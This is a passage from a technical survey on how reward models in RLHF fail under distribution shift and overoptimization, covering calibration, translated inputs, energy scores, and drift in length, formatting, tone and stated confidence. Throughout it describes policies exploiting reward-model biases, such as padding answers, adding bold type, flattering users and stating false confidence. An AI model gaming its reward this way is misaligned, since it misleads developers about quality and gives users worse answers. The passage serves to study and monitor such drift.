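Responses can change without the reward becoming less accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 competition mathematics problems. The reward came from a model with about 27 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that the final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze the reward.

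Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could check the reward on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training. They used *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and the share of correct answers. The reward's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a baseline judge that was built on the same model and used its ordinary next-token probabilities.

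The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the gap did not widen. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key was used as the reward and 72.8% when the reward was random.

However, the average response on MATH500 grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on the answer key lengthened responses by nearly the same amount, which suggests that longer reasoning was part of the improvement. A novelty score sensitive to length would have raised a false alarm.

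Better calibration may not be why exploitation failed to appear. The baseline judge underestimated accuracy, but its gap also stayed within a narrow range, from 0.09 to 0.13. The run was short, the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and it is much clearer whether a final answer is correct than which of two chatbot replies is better. The result comes from one run in one subject, and the researchers' employer built the judge.

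The same reward became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model usually got wrong. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. They attribute this to the calibration data, which mixed easy and hard problems. Here the choice of prompts caused the miscalibration, and a prompt score that identified hard problems could have warned of it before training began.

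### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

Apart from the human evaluations and the mathematics answer key, most of these results measure the gap between one reward model and another. The synthetic experiments can't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Even real human labels can misrepresent what people want, since people sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they intended.

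In the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model scored "a sponge" at 0.48 and the pothole answer at 0.55. The pothole was therefore the better answer by the experiment's own standard, though most people would prefer the sponge.

The experiments by Bukharin and colleagues point to a more serious problem. Their synthetic experiment used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard. When the same model was a target in their second experiment, it rewarded gibberish in the middle of long texts. A policy that learned to write such gibberish could have scored well on both the proxy and the gold model, and the synthetic experiment would have recorded an improvement. The gold model in the 2026 scaling study is a later member of the same family, so it may have similar weaknesses.

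The choice of judge can also change the result. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked that Nemotron model, human annotators counted 83% of the attacks as successful, compared with 71% for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for Llama 405B. Judges that share training data with the reward model may also share its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so they added a second judge that had not been trained on them. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano supplying both the labels and the final verdicts, the win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

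Synthetic labels are also usually too consistent. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold-model reward as better, while people often disagree with each other and with themselves. The 2026 scaling study simulated this disagreement by making labels random when two rewards were close. This changed a third of the labels, and the peak grew just as slowly. But random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate. If most raters prefer longer answers regardless of quality, more comparisons only make the reward model fit that preference more precisely.

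## Experiments that shift prompts and responses separately

When a policy trains against a reward model, its responses change in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the reward model's errors. In a simpler experiment that needs no policy training, researchers test a finished reward model on pairs of responses where they already know which is better. They replace the prompts, the responses or both with unfamiliar ones, and count how often the reward model still picks the better response.

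### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa, a 2021 language model, to compare pairs of summaries in which people had marked one as better. The prompt was the text to summarize, and both prompts and summaries were originally in English. To create a shift, the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

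They also measured calibration error, taking the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring response as the reward model's confidence.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points with English prompts and 5.9 with translated ones. Translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0 points with English summaries and 1.3 with translated ones. Translating the text as well as the summary did not restore the lost accuracy, so a language mismatch, such as a French summary of an English text, does not seem to explain the drop.

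Part of the difference arises because an odd prompt can shift both rewards by the same amount, which affects neither accuracy nor RLHF, while an odd response can change one reward more than the other.

The reward model's scores may also have depended little on the prompt. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of an edit in steps. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model that scores a summary mostly on its fluency would also show a small drop, and its resistance to strange prompts would then be a defect.

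Newer reward models do use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired responses with mismatched prompts and found that the original pairing got the highest reward 94% to 97% of the time. When they replaced the response with a fixed reply, the original prompt got a higher reward than random ones no more often than chance. The small effect of prompts in 2023 may therefore not hold for current reward models.

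### Overconfidence on slightly unusual responses

When LeVine and colleagues lightly edited the words in the summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavy editing, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the unedited summaries. Better calibration here doesn't imply better judgment, because a model that gives two pieces of gibberish similar rewards has a confidence near 50%, which is well calibrated if its accuracy is also near 50%.

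The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words edited, which is in the range where the reward model was overconfident. The researchers suggest that the network had been trained on many languages before its reward training, so French was not very different from its earlier data. Policy drift probably falls in this range too, since an optimized policy usually still writes fluent text. If so, the reward model's confidence is a poor way to detect drift.

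### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shifts, with a score borrowed from image and text classification. A classifier computes a number for each class, and that number tends to be high when the input resembles the class's training examples. If all the numbers are low, the input is probably unfamiliar. The *energy score* condenses them into one value, and for a reward model the two responses take the place of the classes:

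$$S(x,y_0,y_1) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)}\big)$$

A higher score means less familiar. Rewards of 3 and 1 give a score of −3.13, while rewards of 0 and −2 give −0.13, even though the confidence is 0.88 in both cases. The researchers chose this score because it requires only the rewards, and developers often don't release a reward model's training data or internal embeddings.

The detector identified translated summaries with an AUROC of 0.728, translated prompts with 0.631, and both together with 0.771. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was about 71% for either shift alone, so translated summaries were no easier to detect than translated prompts at that threshold.

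The energy score treats a high reward as a sign of familiarity, which is a serious problem when monitoring RLHF. In the earlier example with three answers to the Peru question, "I don't know" and "Lima" have proxy rewards of 0 and 1, which give an energy score of −1.31. Two bulleted answers with rewards of 3 each give −3.69. As the policy learns to write the overrated bullets, the score falls, so its responses are rated as more familiar. The score can detect strange text that receives a low reward, but it misses exploitation because the resulting text receives a high reward.

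The energy score also depends on the overall level of reward for each prompt, which reward training leaves arbitrary. This level varies between prompts in real reward models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a set of prompts at the median length, the longer half had a lower mean reward in all 17 released models, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. An energy score would tend to rate the longer prompts as less familiar.

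### Random changes and optimized ones

Translation and random editing don't resemble optimization, which selects responses with high rewards, including rewards that are too high. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that their edits represent any real shift. They also note that heavy editing may make the original preference label wrong, in which case some of the reward model's apparent errors aren't errors.

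Translation has a milder form of the same problem. If translating the summaries makes a good one clumsy or removes a mistake from a bad one, the label becomes less reliable. Translating the prompt doesn't do this because the two summaries stay the same. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore reflect less reliable labels, and the true difference between the two kinds of shift could be smaller.

### New prompts and new response models

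Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead used undamaged text from UltraFeedback. This dataset has four responses to each prompt, drawn from 17 language models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca. The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons, one per prompt, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Four other models, from the Gemma, OLMo, SmolLM and Mistral families, then wrote new responses to the same prompts and to held-out ones.

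This gives four test sets. The researchers report accuracy for the set with familiar prompts and familiar response models. For the other three, they report Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of response pairs ranked in the same order as the gold standard minus the share ranked in the opposite order. If there are no ties, accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. The results for standard reward models, with $\tau$ converted to accuracy, are as follows.

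| Reward model | Neither new | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts changed reward-model accuracy by less than one point. Responses from new models lowered it by 3.8 to 6.1 points, even on prompts from the training set. This drop, measured with newer reward models and natural text, is about as large as the one translation caused in a 2023 experiment.

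However, the new prompts came from the same dataset as the original ones, so they were not unusual. That matches ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't show how much a real prompt shift would reduce accuracy. The new responses may also have been harder to rank. The original pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models, while the four new models were all small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters). If their responses were closer in quality, the reward model's accuracy would have fallen even on responses similar to its training data.

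Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the lengths of the reward model's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes rewards. Standard training makes these lengths vary more and more, and they shift on unseen data. The researchers added a penalty that pulls the average reward in each training batch toward zero, similar to the term Eisenstein and colleagues used for pairs of answers. For the larger Qwen model, accuracy with both new prompts and new response models rose from 79.4% to 80.5%.

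That seemingly small gain mattered more in RLHF. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each version of the reward model, using the held-out prompts. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept improving with the penalized one.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. In RLHF the policy and the reward model often share a base model, so responses typical of that base model could get a small bonus unrelated to quality.

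### Explicit and implied reward models

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward model whose reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy. Lin and colleagues, who distinguish prompt shift from response shift, compared these implied reward models with explicit ones trained on the same comparisons.

The response-shift experiment kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had gone through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labeled which responses were better. This shift is closer to policy drift than translation is, because preference training changed the second version. In the prompt-shift experiment, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts.

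The prompt shift also changed the responses, since a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. This is hard to avoid with natural data, because changing the prompt nearly always changes which responses make sense.

In a larger comparison, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implied reward models on one of three datasets and tested them on five others, which changes prompts and responses together. Their main figures, a mean drop of 3 points and a maximum of 7, describe how far the implied models fell behind the explicit ones. Moving to new datasets caused a much larger loss, averaging 10.4 points for explicit models and 13.2 for implied ones across three language models and three training sets.

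Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then paraphrased or translated the test responses, changing the wording but keeping the meaning. Explicit reward models performed better on these responses, while implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code.

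Their explanation is that an explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden state, which is often similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise the reward of one wording while leaving the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lowering it. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implied reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a task of finding routes through a graph, an implied reward model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but couldn't produce any.

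*reWordBench* (2025) reports that changing an input without changing its meaning can push an explicit reward model's accuracy below random guessing. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat comparisons. A policy that changes only its phrasing can therefore make its reward less reliable. The size of the effect depends on how developers built and trained the reward model.

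### The same mathematics problems, a different style of reasoning

*Process reward models* score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested one on seven language models' solutions to the same three sets of mathematics problems. Four were standard mathematical models, and three were reasoning models, which write long passages of trial, doubt and checking before they answer. At each step, the language model wrote five possible continuations, and the process reward model picked one.

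This raised the standard models' accuracy on every problem set, by an average of 6.9 points compared with a single unguided attempt. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. On MATH500, for example, Mathstral rose from 40% to 54.6%, while a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 54% to 49.4%.

In the ninth case, a large exception, the same Llama model rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Given this result, Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that guidance consistently fails for reasoning models is too strong. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to cause the failures, because DeepSeekMath gained on all three sets even though it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but without learning to write long reasoning.

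To find out what the process reward model was responding to, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They found 50 features that were reliably more active on reasoning models' text. Forty of them responded to formatting, such as whitespace, special characters and punctuation, and only ten to mathematical content.

This fits the idea that a new style misled the reward model, but doesn't prove it. The researchers selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, which obviously differ in style. They didn't test whether switching those features off would change the rewards or improve the guidance. Choosing between steps may also work badly for reasoning models because these models often correct their mistakes later, so a step that looks wrong can still lead to the right answer.

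A response score could easily tell the reasoning models from the others, though it would not have predicted the gain on OlympiadBench.

### What unfamiliar prompts predict

Reward models make more errors on new kinds of task. Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. One of them, trained on UltraFeedback, judged 77.7% of comparisons correctly on that dataset. Its accuracy fell only to 74.4% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which are also general chat, but it fell to 62.5% on summaries and 58.0% on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

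The same researchers tested these models on the original RewardBench, which separates comparisons by type:

| Training data | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 89.6% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 62.0% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% |

The reward model trained on Arena conversations did worse than random guessing on safety, while the one trained on comparisons that included harmful requests got nearly three quarters right. A developer who planned to use the Arena model on such requests could use a prompt score to spot the risk before the policy wrote any responses. The score would help less with the hard chat comparisons, where all three models did worse than chance, because those prompts may look like ordinary chat.

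These losses are only partly due to prompts, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them. For example, GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback while people labeled Anthropic's comparisons, so a reward model can lose accuracy just because the labels reflect different preferences. Translation gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of prompts, about two points.

Some unfamiliar datasets are also easier than familiar ones. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a standard reward model on 400,000 comparisons. Its accuracy was 72.1% on held-out data from the same collection. On two datasets with different prompts and responses, it was 71.2% (MT-Bench) and 73.4% (HHH-Alignment). A novelty alarm on HHH-Alignment would have seemed false, since accuracy was higher there than on the original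 collection. Yet when Yang and colleagues also trained the reward model to keep its ability to generate text, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and by only 1.1 on the original collection. The standard model had been making avoidable errors on the unfamiliar data that could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

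## Text measurements: length, formatting, tone and hedging during training

Simple text measurements can show how a model's writing has changed, while a distance score may show only that it has changed. These measurements include the number of tokens in an answer, the share of answers with bullets, the frequency of apologies, and the level of confidence expressed. Because they are computed from the responses, they can detect drift even when the set of prompts is fixed.

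The cause of the drift depends partly on the reward. A *learned reward* comes from a reward model and can be higher for long answers or bold type because raters preferred them. A *rule-based reward* checks the answer mechanically, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against tests. Style usually doesn't affect this reward, but training with it can still change style a great deal.

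### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Answer length varies much more between prompts than between checkpoints, so a developer should run both checkpoints on the same prompts and measure the change in length for each prompt. Here is an invented example with five prompts.

| Prompt | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in tokens | Change in reward | Answer that a blind rater prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
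| What is the capital of Peru? | 10 | 60 | +50 | +0.9 | Before |
| How many kilometers are in five miles? | 40 | 85 | +45 | +0.7 | Before |
| Why is the sky blue? | 150 | 210 | +60 | +0.5 | After |
| How do I make flatbread? | 300 | 340 | +40 | +0.2 | After |
| Write a short essay about tides. | 500 | 555 | +55 | +0.3 | After |

The average response length rises from 200 to 250 tokens between the two checkpoints. If the developer treats the two sets of lengths as unrelated samples, the standard error of that difference is about 130 tokens, and the change looks like noise. Subtracting the lengths prompt by prompt reduces the standard error to 3.5 tokens, because it removes the variation between prompts, such as essays being longer than one-word facts at both checkpoints. A conditional distance has a similar effect for embeddings.

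Length alone shows only that the policy has drifted. The last two columns help show whether the drift is exploitation. The reward rose on all five prompts, but for the two short factual questions the rater preferred the earlier answers, so those are the ones to investigate. A real test would need hundreds of prompts, several answers to each and more than one rater. It should also compare two batches from the same checkpoint to measure the variation from random sampling.

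*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares a model's results on the same prompts at two points in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with GRPO on four tasks with checkable answers. The reward was the probability that a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned to having written the answer itself, rather than whether the answer was correct. Each run went through its 1,000 prompts twice. From the first pass to the second, the average probability rose in all twelve runs, while the share of correct answers rose in ten and fell in two. On database queries, the probability for incorrect answers rose from 36–40% to 47–49%, while for correct answers it stayed near 95%. Part of the gain in reward therefore came from wrong answers that the larger model rated as more likely to be its own.

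### Length under a learned reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer responses. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: web questions with human labels, technical questions with labels derived from upvotes, and conversations with automatically generated preferences.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
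|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The second row comes from sorting answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On the web questions, nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer groups. The 2% not due to length is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few groups had enough of both. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share not due to length was 15%. The technical questions may look better partly because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length.

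For the last row they threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, with the formula

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the answer has the target length $L$. This did about as well as the learned reward. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and such judges may themselves favor long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation. On the web questions, the length-only policy averaged just 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length had evidently changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to find more descriptive things to write.

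The reward models favored longer answers, although in all three datasets the preferred answer was the longer one only slightly more often than not. The correlation between reward and length within a batch was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons by length, the correlation on web questions vanished, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On conversations the correlation stayed at 0.62. They also tried stronger KL penalties, explicit length penalties and leaving long answers out of training, but in every run that trained successfully, answers still ended up longer than the starting model's.

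Newer models show the same pattern in a milder form. In the baseline runs of *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, ordinary reinforcement learning against a strong public reward model made answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters 43% longer on average. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, stayed at 6.4. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses an automatic judge, rose by 10.2 points, but by only 6.4 points after a correction for length. The paper's own method, which keeps adjusting the reward model during training, gave a higher corrected win rate with shorter answers, so some of the baseline's extra length was unnecessary.

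But correcting for length does not end overoptimization, so a developer who tracks only length would miss other problems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. As the policy moved further from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell, even though these methods train no separate reward model. With looser limits on KL divergence, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. Adding a length penalty changed the shape of the curve, but the win rate still fell at high divergence, and the researchers think the penalty may have made the problem worse.

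They also measured how well the length of an answer predicts the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy. Length predicted it best in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and in runs that stayed close to the reference. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on simple features first. If they are right, a low KL divergence does not guarantee that length is under control, because longer answers may account for much of that small divergence.

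### Length under other rewards

With rule-based rewards, length can rise or fall sharply. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model on one mathematics problem at a time. Training on a hard problem often lowered accuracy sharply, sometimes below its starting level, and could teach the model to skip necessary steps.

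The paper explains that rewarding correct answers can do harm, because on hard problems the few attempts that earn a reward may be lucky guesses. In one example, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so it earned full reward under the rule, and GRPO then reinforced the habit of answering without reasoning. An alarm that goes off only when answers get longer would have missed this.

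Short answers can still be accurate. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* also trained the small Qwen model with an answer key as the reward. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one run's answers fell from 82 tokens to at most five by step 15, because the model stopped explaining and just gave a letter. Despite this large drift, its final accuracy was 67.9%, up from 57.9% before training and slightly below the 68.9% and 70.3% of the two other runs, although users who wanted an explanation would have lost it. All three runs used the same reward and questions, but one of the others also collapsed and then recovered after step 1,400, while the third never collapsed.

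Whether answers grow or shrink during training can depend on small choices in the setup. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. Under the paper's own reward, which also scores the reasoning, answers grew until training became unstable when the length penalty was left out. With the penalty, length stayed within a narrow band.

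*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines rewards computed from the model's own signals, with no answer key. In the baseline run, answers grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the length limit, while accuracy on programming problems fell from a peak of 16.6% to 13.9%. With a KL penalty added, answers shrank to about 1,038 tokens, but accuracy still fell, from 16.0% to 12.7%. A developer watching only for long answers might have missed this second decline.

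Average length can also hide a difference between correct and incorrect answers. In a run described in *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while incorrect ones grew until most of their averages were between 9,000 and 12,000. The reward penalized length only when the answer was correct. The overall average can also change just because accuracy does. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens and incorrect ones 10,000, an increase in accuracy from 50% to 70% lowers the overall average from 7,000 to 5,800, although neither group has become shorter. Where an answer key exists, developers should track the two groups separately.

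### Formatting

Formatting is easy to count because bold type, bullets and emojis leave recognizable characters in the text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor it. For each kind of formatting, they collected 200 responses that used it and made a copy of each without it. An unbiased judge should pick the formatted version about half the time. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo and three open reward models.

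| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All four favored bold type, but they differed strongly on emojis, so there is no single "RLHF style" that a monitor could look for in advance. Training against FsfairX would reward a policy for dropping emojis, while training on GPT-4's judgments would reward it for adding them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favors lists more than the original did, which shows that fixing one bias can worsen another.

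These preferences come partly from the comparison data, and a small number of biased pairs can produce them. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing lists from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, and the resulting reward model picked the list version 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the only difference was that the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, the model picked the list version 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it did so 77.5% of the time. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model picked the bold version from 57.5% to 88%.

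Next they trained policies against the biased reward models and measured drift directly by counting formatted answers to a fixed set of test questions. Bold type and lists became more common, and the increase was larger with online methods, where the policy keeps writing new answers and getting them scored, than with DPO on a fixed batch. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, online DPO was about as biased as ordinary DPO on 60,000. A Llama model that already tended to use formatting used more of it even when trained against the reward model that had been trained without formatted examples.

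The researchers argue that a policy can add bullets much more easily than it can improve the content. These runs don't show whether the content got better or worse. The researchers tracked overall progress with AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, and GPT-4 has the same biases. In some of their examples, bold type led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content.

Deleting all formatted comparisons removed 57% of the data in the main experiment and made the reward model less accurate. A better option was to give the reward model two outputs, train one to capture the formatting preference, and then use only the other. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and that for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss on RewardBench.

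### A format that drifted while the reward fell

In the examples so far, the policy had something to gain from its new style, but a run in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* shows that style can change without such a gain. The model was trained to write SQL database queries, and the reward was DeepSeek's estimate of the probability that the query was correct. None of the first 400 responses wrapped the query in explanatory prose, but 391 of the last 400 did.

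The average reward, a log-probability, fell from −1.10 to −1.41 over the same period, so the policy had not learned a trick that the judge overrated. The judge still rated 270 of those 391 responses more likely correct than not. But the automatic test accepted only a bare query or a single block of code, so it rejected almost all of the responses and recorded 0% accuracy on new questions. The two other runs with the same reward averaged about 61%.

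We call this policy drift without exploitation because the policy gained no reward from it, so watching for a rising reward would not have revealed the problem. Response length would have revealed it, since it grew from about 30 tokens to 67 while every other run on this task stayed between 21 and 41. Counting the queries wrapped in prose would have shown it even more clearly.

A format can drift like this when the reward hardly distinguishes between the alternatives. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that if two actions are tied for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. Regularization softens the jump. For the KL-regularized policy described earlier, the odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ are

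$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $a$ has a reward 0.01 higher than $b$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by about 1.1. If $\beta$ is 0.001, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the policy practically stops writing $b$. GRPO may add to the effect because it divides by the standard deviation within each group, so a tiny difference in reward can count as much as a large one.

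The theory explains why a format that barely affects the reward might be unstable, but not why the policy in the SQL run moved to a format with a lower average reward. Chance early in training is a plausible cause, since the other two runs never drifted this way.

### Tone

Tone is harder to count than bullets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested tone with pairs of answers, using a language model to rewrite one answer in each pair to exaggerate a single feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure. The flattering version praises the user's question as insightful, and the vague version makes several broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Because any rewriting leaves traces, they had the model rewrite the plain answer too.

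The researchers collected 100 questions for each feature and three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, then scored the pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness. They chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, since people mostly liked the lists too. If the five bullets about Lima are a mistake, the problem may be using a list for that question rather than a general liking for lists that people don't share.

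In the sycophancy comparison, people and reward models both chose flattering answers about half the time, while language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human labels with a model's judgments could therefore introduce a bias that their raters didn't have.

To look for the origin of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance for such a strong bias. Across all five features, which include length, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. Reward models seem to exaggerate weak tendencies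 in the data, although the study doesn't vary the data and so can't prove it. Further training on pairs that labeled the exaggerated version as the worse answer reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The study tested judges and trained no policies, so it shows which tones could raise a policy's scores, but not how far any policy moved. Tone did shift in the policy that learned to apologize more and more, and in two episodes with deployed ChatGPT models, one involving flattery and the other goblins. A developer who suspects a particular tone can count its typical phrases in answers to a fixed set of prompts. But nobody would have thought to count apologies before they appeared, so it also helps to compare the frequencies of all words and short phrases between checkpoints, then read the answers that contain the fastest-growing ones.

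Style doesn't dominate every model-based reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* describes each response by 22 surface features, such as length, the share of bulleted lines, and the frequency of hedging words and of first-person words. The reward was again DeepSeek's probability of having written the answer. The surface features explained only 1% to 5% of the variance in reward beyond what correctness and prompt difficulty explained. Correctness explained 14% to 20% beyond what the surface features explained. The tasks had definite answers, and style probably matters more where quality is a matter of taste.

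### Hedging and stated confidence

If a reward model favors confident answers, RLHF should make a model hedge less. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor confidence by adding a final line to RewardBench answers, stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of a good answer differed only in this number, the reward model ArmoRM picked the confident copy 2,884 times and the unconfident one 89 times. With bad answers, it still picked the confident copy 2,598 times and the unconfident one 374 times.

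Stated confidence could outweigh the quality of the answer. Without confidence statements, ArmoRM rated the better answer higher in 2,737 cases and the worse one higher in 231. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high confidence and the better one a low confidence, ArmoRM rated the worse one higher in 1,754 cases and the better one higher in 1,198. A DPO-trained model used as a reward model had a much weaker bias. It rated the confident copy of a good answer higher in 1,780 cases and lower in 1,205.

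The effect on trained policies is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened the calibration of stated confidence, but their results are mixed. They compared two models before and after RLHF on six question sets, with and without written reasoning. Calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

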